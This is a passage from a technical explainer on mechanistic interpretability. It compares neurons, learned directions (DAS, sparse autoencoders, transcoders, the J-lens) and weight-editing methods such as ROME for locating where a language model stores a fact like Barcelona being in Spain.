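The second test is meant to exclude neurons that depend on each other but respond to different things. The procedure repeats from each neuron it adds until it finds no further links. For a picture of a scoreboard, it produced 17 circuits, which seemed to represent things like the sky, flags and a clock.

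Kwon and colleagues then removed all the circuits for an image in four networks. Over 100 images, the average score for the image's class fell by 8.60, from about 18. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.35, and removing neurons outside the circuits lowered it by less than 2. The circuits therefore contain neurons that the classifier needs. But the search starts from highly active neurons, so equally active neurons outside the circuits would have been a fairer comparison. The test also removes all the circuits together, so it can't show that the "flag" circuit represents flags. The main support for the labels is a user study in which 33 participants rated the circuits' relevance to the image at an average of 3.65 out of 5.

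An individual error allows a more specific test. One network mistook a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit that responded to soccer balls raised the score of the correct breed. To test the link between Barcelona and Spain, a researcher could silence the suspected neurons and check whether "Spain" becomes less likely while the model can still name the city's language.

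### When a neuron is the wrong unit

A long list of neurons is the first warning. To measure its length, let $e_u$ be the absolute effect of patching neuron $u$ alone:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_u e_u\big)^2}{\sum_u e_u^2}$$

This number is 1 if one neuron has the whole effect and 1,000 if 1,000 neurons share it equally. In the second case, describing any one neuron explains almost nothing about the concept. A combination of all 1,000, which is a direction in the layer's activations, may describe the concept much better.

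Weak effects from single neurons are more ambiguous, because neurons can compensate for one another. Patching increasingly large groups of top-ranked neurons, as with heads, helps show whether the concept depends on a few neurons or many. If eight neurons together restore most of the preference for "Spain" although each alone does little, it is reasonable to treat them as a unit. If the effect keeps growing slowly as the group expands to hundreds of neurons, the concept is probably spread across the layer.

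Researchers can easily miss a neuron's unrelated triggers because they tend to look only at the texts that activate it most. A neuron may respond most strongly to Spanish cities but also respond moderately to recipes and dates, and those moderate activations may account for more of its output on most text. Sampling texts from the whole range of activations reveals this better than looking at the top 25 texts.

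These signs apply to a particular concept in a particular layer. The plural neuron and the gender neurons suggest that some neurons are useful units, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that neurons are almost as interpretable as learned features. Finding neurons requires no extra training, so it makes sense to test them first and move on to directions if the list stays long or the triggers remain mixed.

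## Looking for directions instead of neurons

A concept may lie along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron. A hypothetical layer with two neurons, whose activations can be negative, shows how this can happen.

| City | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Madrid | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Beijing | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Shanghai | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

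The sum of the two neurons' values gives the country (+2 for Spain, −2 for China), and the difference separates capitals from other cities. Neither neuron alone is enough to identify the country or the capitals, because neuron 1 has the same value for Barcelona and Beijing, and neuron 2 has the same value for Madrid and Shanghai.

Suppose we want to move Barcelona to China and change nothing else. Copying neuron 1 from the Beijing run has no effect. Copying neuron 2 gives (0, −2), which is Beijing, so the city has also become a capital. But copying only the part of the activation along the direction (1, 1) gives (−2, 0), the vector for Shanghai, which is in China but is not the capital.

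In a real layer with thousands of dimensions, the researcher has to find this direction. Supervised methods look for a direction that matches a concept chosen in advance. Unsupervised methods break the activations into many directions, and the researcher then has to work out what each one represents.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), the best-known supervised method. It starts from pairs of prompts, a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $s$, with activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen layer and position. Let $U$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular and have length 1. These columns span the subspace that is supposed to hold the concept. The exchange replaces the base activation with

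$$h^* = h_b + U U^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

which has the source's values inside the subspace and the base's values everywhere else. Training looks for the $U$ that minimizes

$$-\sum_{(b,s)} \log p\big(y^*_{b,s} \,\big|\, b,\; h_b \leftarrow h^*\big)$$

where $y^*_{b,s}$ is the answer the model should give if only the chosen concept had changed. The model's own weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only $U$.

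To isolate the country, the training data need two kinds of pairs. In the first, the base prompt asks for Barcelona's country, the source city is Beijing, and $y^*$ is "China". In the second, the source city is still Beijing, but the base prompt asks whether Barcelona is a capital, and $y^*$ stays "no". Without the second kind, training could find a subspace that carries the city's whole identity. This can also happen if $k$ is too large, so it makes sense to start with one or two dimensions and add more only if accuracy on new pairs improves.

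The usual score is the share of test pairs for which the exchange produces the expected answer. As with probes, the test cities should not appear in the training pairs.

### Patches that work through a dormant route

DAS rewards any direction that changes the output in the right way, whether or not the model normally uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in 2023 that this can create an illusion, which a second invented layer illustrates:

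- Neuron 1 is +1 for Barcelona and −1 for Beijing, but no later component reads it.
- Neuron 2 is 0 for both cities, but a later component would raise "Spain" if this neuron became active.

In this example, the layer doesn't affect the answer, which the network computes elsewhere. Neuron 1 differs between the two runs but is disconnected from the output, while neuron 2 can affect the output but is inactive in both runs. If we copy the whole layer from the Barcelona run into the Beijing run, the activation changes from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and the output stays the same. But if we copy only the part along the direction (1, 1), the activation becomes (0, 1). The difference in neuron 1 has now activated neuron 2, which makes "Spain" more likely.

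Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in trained models, both for the sentences about John and Mary and for factual recall. They also showed that subspace patching can work. For the John and Mary sentences, it succeeded at a place where earlier circuit analysis had already established that the model carries the relevant information.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The geometry explains part of their objection. When a concept is spread over many neurons, its direction will often include a component that later layers ignore, so finding one doesn't discredit the direction.

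The reply weakens the case for rejecting a subspace on that ground alone, but the arithmetic of the dormant route is still correct. The most useful precaution is to patch the whole component first. If that has little effect but patching a single direction within it has a large effect, more evidence is needed for the subspace. Cancelling effects could also explain this pattern, so the researcher should check whether the patched activation takes values that occur on ordinary prompts. In the example, this check would expose the problem because neuron 2 is inactive on both city prompts.

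### Sparse autoencoders

Without a hypothesis about which concept to look for, a researcher can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a large collection of saved activations. An encoder turns each activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

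ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and there are many more directions than dimensions. Training minimizes

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most features to zero. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, but the penalty also shrinks the features that remain. If an activation consists of one feature with strength 3, the loss for an estimate $f$ is $(3 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 3 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 2.5 instead of 3. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest features.

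Another common problem is dead features, which no input in the training set activates. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two remedies: reinitializing these features during training, and adding a term to the loss that gives them something to reconstruct.

To find a feature for Spain, one can encode the activations from the Barcelona and Beijing prompts and list the features whose strengths differ most. One can then patch each candidate like a neuron, by adding $(f_i' - f_i)\, d_i$ to the original activation, where $f_i'$ is the feature's strength on the other prompt. Changing the original activation is better than inserting the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, because the reconstruction error would also change the output.

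The list of features depends on the autoencoder. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that these features are not the only way to decompose the model's activity. It cites Leask and colleagues, who found in 2025 that larger autoencoders contain features that smaller ones miss, and that features can be broken down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". The lack of a "Spain" feature in one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the model has no "Spain" direction.

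### Naming a feature automatically

An autoencoder can have millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model name them. Bills and colleagues' procedure for neurons also works for features. One model reads the texts that activate the feature most and writes a short description. A second model uses only this description to predict how strongly the feature activates on each token of other texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

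The scores for neurons were mostly poor. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL reached 0.8 out of 1. Even a high score may partly reflect the second model's skill at guessing patterns. The first model also tends to write descriptions that are too broad, such as "places" for a feature that responds only to Spanish cities.

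Naming a feature after the text that activates it leaves out its effect on the output. For example, a feature might respond to Barcelona and make words about football more likely. In some evaluations, researchers therefore also strengthen the feature and check whether the model's text changes in the way they would expect from the description. One can also test a feature labelled "Spain" on near misses, such as Portuguese cities and Latin American texts in Spanish, to see whether it tracks the country, the region or the language.

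### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE shows which features are present in one activation, but not how a layer computes them. A transcoder replaces the layer itself. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output through a sparse list of features, with the loss

$$L = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Each feature has an input direction that determines when it is active and an output direction that it adds to the stream. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later MLP outputs.

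Researchers at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other on a single prompt. They hold the attention weights and normalization at the values from that prompt. The path from one feature to the next is then linear, and the influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \; d_s^{\top} M\, e_t$$

where $d_s$ is the output direction of $s$, $e_t$ is the input direction of $t$, and $M$ stands for everything the frozen attention heads and the residual stream do in between. Separate nodes represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The researchers prune the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

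### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have relied on a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

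The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promoted the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas and capital-name features activated features that promoted "Austin". The Dallas features also had a weaker direct connection to "Austin".

A graph is a hypothesis about the model, because the transcoder might reproduce a layer's output by a different computation. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the hypothesis by intervening on the model itself. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

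| Features inserted in place of Texas | Answer |
|---|---|
| California | Sacramento |
| Georgia | Atlanta |
| British Columbia | Victoria |
| China | Beijing |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

This is strong evidence that the later step takes a place as input and looks up its capital, since no version of the prompt mentions Sacramento or Constantinople. Some swaps needed a stronger activation than the Texas features normally have, so they are weaker evidence of how the model normally works.

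Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and this example is one of those successes. Because the method freezes the attention weights, a graph cannot show why a head attends to "Dallas".

### How well directions isolate a city's country

The second track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods for finding a named variable in a model's activations. One of its tasks, RAVEL, is close to the running example. The model has to name the country, continent or language of a city, and the method has to find the part of the activation that carries one of these attributes, so that changing that part leaves the others intact.

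*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reported that DAS did best on this track and that SAE features were no better than neurons. "Neurons" here means the individual coordinates of whatever vector a method examines, including the residual stream. The scores below, from Arad and colleagues, are the percentage of exchanges that gave the expected answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. "Mask" means that training selects which coordinates, principal components or features to exchange. The carry is the 1 carried over when adding two-digit numbers.

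| Method | Country, Gemma-2 2B | Country, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 57 (67) | 58 (64) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over coordinates | 53 (65) | 53 (59) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 47 (53) | 48 (54) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over SAE features | 49 (56) | 50 (57) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Exchange of the full vector | 49 (57) | 47 (53) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
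| DAS with tanh | not run | 70 (79) | not run | 53 (65) |
| DAS with an extra network | not run | 70 (78) | not run | not run |

For the country, choosing SAE features was hardly better than swapping the full vector. Supervision alone doesn't explain why DAS did better, because the mask over plain coordinates also used supervision and also beat the SAE features. But for the carry in Gemma, DAS reached only 35% at its best layer, compared with 44% for SAE features.

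The last two rows come from the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, where one team entered two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through tanh, which squeezes values between −1 and 1. The other adds a small network during training. Both raised the average for the country in Llama from 58% to 70%, with similar gains for continent and language. On the carry, the tanh version was no better than ordinary DAS.

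Arad and colleagues, drawing on work by Sutter and colleagues, warn that such non-linear methods, if flexible enough, can find almost any variable, even one that the model does not contain, much as a large probe can memorize its labels. The tanh version did about as well as the more flexible one, which is somewhat reassuring. A better check would be to run the same search on a network with random weights, where a high score could only come from the method.

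### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Other researchers tested in 2025 whether SAE features help detect a known concept. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the activations worked very well, including on kinds of request missing from its training data. Probes restricted to SAE features generalized less well, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on more than a hundred classification datasets, including ones with few examples or wrong labels, and found that SAE features gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

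Researchers who still use SAEs mostly accept these results but dispute how broadly they apply. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are poor for acting on known concepts but good for discovering unknown ones, which a probe cannot do.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify a person's profession from a biography, using data in which profession and gender coincided completely. A person then read the descriptions of the SAE features that the classifier relied on and removed the ones related to gender. This improved accuracy on balanced data without any examples that separated the two concepts. An ordinary probe trained on the same data could not have told profession from gender.

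For the link between Barcelona and Spain, we already know the concept and can easily write labelled pairs, so the benchmark results favour DAS. An SAE may still be useful first. For instance, it could show that the model distinguishes Catalonia from the rest of Spain, which we could then test with suitable prompts.

### Directions for words the model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) start instead from the model's vocabulary. They look for the direction in each layer that makes the model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later in the text. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one vector with respect to another.

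For layer $l$, they compute how a small change in the stream $x_t^l$ at position $t$ affects the final stream at that position and all later ones, then average the result:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{l}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average is over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying $J_l$ by the output matrix gives one direction $v_w$ for every word $w$ in the vocabulary. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, by contrast, tends to show the final answer when the model is still at an intermediate step.

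The same directions allow a swap without a second prompt. Let $V$ contain the directions of two words. The experimenters calculate the activation's coordinates $c = V^{+}x$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, exchange the two numbers to get $c'$, and set

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + V(c' - c)$$

Everything outside these two directions stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer to "6", though neither word appears in the prompt.

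On 50 such two-step questions, the swap put the expected new answer first in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To test whether the direction for "spider" already contains some of "8", Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the final answers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept "spider" before it has computed the number of legs.

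Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent together. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

One result is especially relevant to anyone who looks for a concept with a probe. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for the intermediate concept from average activations. They then split it into a part made of at most 25 J-lens directions and a remainder:

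| Part of the direction exchanged | Share of its variance | Expected new answer |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens part | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens coordinates held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

Most of the direction thus had little effect on the answer except through the J-lens part. A probe can therefore measure a concept accurately while pointing mostly along directions that matter little for the task.

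### How far the J-lens results generalize

The J-lens has a direction only for words that are single tokens, and its output is hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers. That could mean that early layers contain no such concepts, or that the method cannot detect them. Gurnee and colleagues also report that, early in the middle layers, some SAE features seem to match the model's shared directions better than J-lens vectors do. This may be because an SAE feature need not correspond to a single token.

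It is unclear how much recalling a simple fact depends on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues count one-step recall among the tasks that can largely do without them. But when they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell well below that of a smaller model. It would be wise to run the swap on the actual Barcelona prompts before relying on either result.

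The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, but in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. On some prompts in his tests, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda describes the J-lens as a noisy approximation and expects the noise to matter more for interventions than for reading.

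*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. It fitted the lens on 30 text sequences and then on 150, far fewer than the original 1,000. But Nanda found that ten prompts of 128 tokens seemed to be enough for his model, so the small sample may not explain the failure. GPT-2 is much smaller than the other models, and the method may not work at that size. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* provides fitted lenses for open models, which makes it easier to check the method on a particular model.

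### Neurons as a baseline

These results don't rule out neurons as a useful unit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers moved on to learned features without measuring how much they gained. When Anthropic compared its cross-layer transcoders with neurons, it chose the neurons by how active they were and did not report results for neurons traced with gradients. The tests on knowledge neurons showed that ranking by activation is a weak method, so the comparison may have underestimated neurons. The paper recommends including neurons as a baseline for every new feature-learning method, but acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

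The question is hard to settle in ordinary models because nobody knows their true features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) addresses this with a language model designed for such tests. Each of its MLP layers keeps exactly $K$ neurons active at a time, which forces the neurons to specialize. Researchers can then train an SAE or a transcoder on the model and check whether the learned directions match the vectors of the known neurons. A method that fails this test would be hard to trust on other models, though passing wouldn't guarantee that it works in a model whose concepts overlap.

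For a known concept such as a city's country, one can train DAS on the prompt pairs used for the neuron search, then compare the learned direction with the top neurons on new cities. If the direction does no better than a few neurons, the neurons are the simpler explanation. If it does much better, and patching the whole component also has a clear effect, the direction is the better candidate to use when searching for the weights that write it.

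## Testing whether the association is stored in the weights found

Suppose the search leads to a group of neurons in layer 8 at the position of "Barcelona". Patching them changes the answer, but they may only relay or amplify a country that layer 5 supplied, as head C of the invented network does with the country from MLP layer A. Testing whether the neurons store the association themselves requires an experiment on the weights. Researchers have mainly tried editing weights to see whether the fact changes, and copying weights from one model into another.

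### Writing a new fact into one layer

After their causal traces, Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), a method that rewrites a single fact. It treats the output matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that maps a key $k$ to a value $v = Wk$. The key is the list of all the neurons' activations at one token, and the value is the vector that the layer adds to the stream. A fact can therefore involve every neuron in the layer, whereas Geva and colleagues had treated each neuron as a separate entry.

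In the course page *Factual Association*, Kowshik and Feucht (2024) explain how a matrix can store pairs of vectors, each made up of a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. If the keys are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, the matrix $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$ returns exactly $v_j$ for the key $k_j$, because the other terms vanish. With more keys than dimensions, the keys can't all be perpendicular, and the best matrix is the one that minimizes the total squared error $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$, where the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values. That matrix satisfies $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$.

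To make the model place Barcelona in China, ROME takes three steps:

1. To get the key $k_*$, run the model on 50 short random texts followed by "Barcelona" and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name.
2. To get the value $v_*$, use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model answer "China" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the loss keeps the predictions after "Barcelona is a" close to the original ones, so that Barcelona remains a city.
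3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$ and the other pairs change as little as possible.

The third step minimizes $\lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert^2$ subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$ and writing $C = KK^{\top}$ leaves

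$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

where the formula for $\Lambda$ follows from inserting $\hat{W}$ into the constraint. The change is one column times one row, so it has rank one. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

The matrix $C$ limits the edit's effect on other facts. Suppose a layer has two neurons and Barcelona's key is (1, 1), but neuron 1 is also active on much other text, so $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (1/9,\, 1)$ and $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_* = 10/9$. The edit adds 0.1 of the required change to neuron 1's output vector and 0.9 to neuron 2's. The layer's output for Barcelona therefore changes by the full required amount, while its output for a text that activates only neuron 1, at strength 1, changes by a tenth of that.

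### What a successful edit proves

Meng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the edited model preferred the new answer, and the percentage in which it still preferred the right answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| Method | New answer, edited prompt | New answer, rephrased prompt | Right answer, similar subjects |
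|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

They also repeated the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject and generalized best around layer 18, close to where causal tracing had peaked. They took this to confirm that the middle MLP layers store facts.

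The invented network shows the gap in that argument. MLP layer B sits between A and C and only copies the country into a number that nothing else in the network uses. We can edit B to subtract 2 from the second number whenever the input is Barcelona. The second number then falls from +1 to −1, head C multiplies it by 4, and the network answers "China". The answer for Beijing stays the same, so the edit is effective and specific, even though B held no link between cities and countries before the edit and A's weights still pair Barcelona with Spain.

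A successful edit shows that the subject is recognizable from the layer's input and that the layer's output at that token can affect the answer. It also shows that the weights can hold a new association, but not that they held the old one. The edit is also narrower than a change of belief. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores the association from the Space Needle to Seattle separately from the one from Seattle to the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits.

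### Whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, an edit at that layer should work better than one elsewhere. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this for individual facts, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared averages. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the effect of restoring MLP outputs, five layers at a time, and then edited the fact separately at nine of the 28 layers. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

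$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. They also fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explains:

| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect at the edited layer | 1.6% |
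| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, probably mostly because edits failed at the last layer. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer, so there was little else for tracing to predict. But tracing also added little on rephrased prompts, where scores varied more. There, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

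Inserting a false fact may be the wrong test, since the new fact need not be stored where the old one was. Hase and colleagues therefore varied the goal of the edit. They used ROME, MEMIT (a version of ROME that spreads the edit over five layers), and fine-tuning of one or five layers.

| Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to the variance explained |
|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 0.2 points |
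| Restore the answer that the model gave with a noisy subject | 1.5 points |
| Erase the right answer | 0.3 points |
| Strengthen the right answer | 1.1 points |
| Produce the right answer despite a noisy subject | 3.2 points |

Causal tracing added little even for the last goal, which closely imitates it. The erasing result is the most informative, because knowing where a fact is stored should help to remove it. Results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. All the facts were short English statements, and neither model had more than 6 billion weights.

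### Competing explanations

Hase and colleagues think that causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change of weights can override it. They suggest that one edited layer can outweigh the contributions of five or ten others, whether it comes before or after them. This fits the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact. The two papers cite the same 2021 study of BERT for opposite claims, one that the order of layers hardly matters and the other that swapping them does great damage. Both claims could be right if only neighbouring layers are interchangeable.

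Another possibility is that tracing does not find storage at all. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with a second and layer 20 with a third. For the Space Needle, rephrasing moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. The weights were the same each time, so a peak that moves with the wording cannot simply mark the layer that holds the fact. But these are only a few examples, and a model might use different stored copies of a fact for different wordings.

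The relation between tracing effects and edit success also varies between models. Park and Jo compared the averages of both across layers in their two diffusion models. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effect had declined. Three localization methods agreed in Dream, so an error in tracing alone would not explain the mismatch.

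Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) edits the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect, and found that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work supports Hase and colleagues, and chooses layers using gradients for both the old and the new fact rather than tracing. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tracing but spreads the edit across layers. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions of a rule had their largest effects in layers 2 to 4, while instances of the rule peaked in layers 13 to 15, so it edits the two groups separately.

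In direct comparisons, the gains from tracing look modest. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited Gemma 3 with a trained editing network. Choosing layers by tracing instead of always taking the last three raised the success rate from 94.77 to 95.22. A finer-grained measure of generalization rose from 70.90 to 75.01, but the corresponding measure of side effects worsened from 19.83 to 17.43. Someone who only needs an edit that works can test several layer ranges on a sample of facts, as *Circuit-Diff* (2026) did with eight ranges and 1,000 facts in Gemma-2-2B.

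### Editing and unlearning with finer localization

Whole layers may be too coarse a unit, or tracing may select the wrong parts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues for editing the MLP layers that look up a fact rather than the components that later extract the answer. If an edit only blocks extraction, the fact is still in the residual stream, and an attacker might retrieve it another way. For facts about athletes, the paper follows Nanda and colleagues in locating the lookup with probes that read the athlete's sport at each layer.

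An edit at a well-chosen place should be compared with equally good edits elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, 2025) made this comparison for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They trained probes on all 1,024 attention heads and selected the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate. Adding a "truthful" direction to those heads improved the model's answers significantly more than adding one to 16 random heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Most researchers would have accepted this as good evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

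However, the probes and the added directions both came from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe also got a poor direction. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. Editing the 16 selected heads then worked about as well as fine-tuning across all layers, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five were also as effective, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

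They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence of where a behaviour is encoded. The experiment covers one model and a broad behaviour, which may be easier to influence from many places than one fact about Barcelona. Location also mattered somewhat, since 19 of the 24 single heads did less well. Still, the result means an edit at the suspected neurons should always be compared with a trained edit at random neurons in the same layer.

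Unlearning, which aims to remove information from a trained model, has the same difficulty. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Lee and colleagues that success at unlearning did not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localization had selected. Nobody knew where those models stored the information, so Boglioni and colleagues built models for which they knew the location. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on text that included personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

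They then used three unlearning methods to try to remove some of the details and checked which weights had changed. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen storage weight looks more modified than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, but it suppressed the addresses almost as well as an oracle method that was given the storage weights and scored 0.915. Good results on the output were therefore almost no indication of whether a method had found the storage weights.

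The methods differed when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the addresses by training the models on other people's details. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex, the two methods that select parts of the network before editing, leaked many. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the oracle was no more resistant than SimNPO. The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, so its advantage may not come entirely from location. Any method that works on whole layers will have difficulty matching storage scattered over random single weights, and such storage may not resemble what ordinary training produces.

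Even so, this is the best evidence that correct localization can help, and it suggests a way to reconcile the results. Edits in many places can override an answer, so a successful override is weak evidence of where the fact is stored. Removing a fact permanently may require changing the weights that hold it.

A small edit can also have practical advantages. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained models to avoid errors that people had corrected in AI agents. In Qwen, a localized edit of 3.3 million parameters left a slightly higher burden of human interventions than training 15 million parameters across all layers (0.225 against 0.205), but the model kept more of its ability to ask legitimate clarifying questions. This met the paper's preset criterion for localization to be worth the effort. However, the localized edit also changed fewer weights, so the comparison does not show whether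 the benefit came from choosing the right location or from changing fewer weights.

### A different pattern in text-to-image models

Findings about storage also depend on the type of model. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Basu and colleagues applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion, where a text encoder processes the caption and a second network produces the image. In the image network, information about attributes such as style or colour was spread over many components, and different attributes involved different sets of components. In the text encoder, they found only one causal site for all the attributes, in the first self-attention layer at the last token of the caption's subject.

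Meng and colleagues had identified middle MLP layers at that token in GPT models, so the site can differ even between two networks that process text. Basu and colleagues then removed or changed concepts by editing that one attention layer with a closed-form update. The edits show that the site is useful for changing concepts, but for the reasons above they don't prove that its weights store what an artist's style looks like. The text encoder never produces an image, so it may only supply the signal that the image network turns into the style.

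### Copying weights between two models

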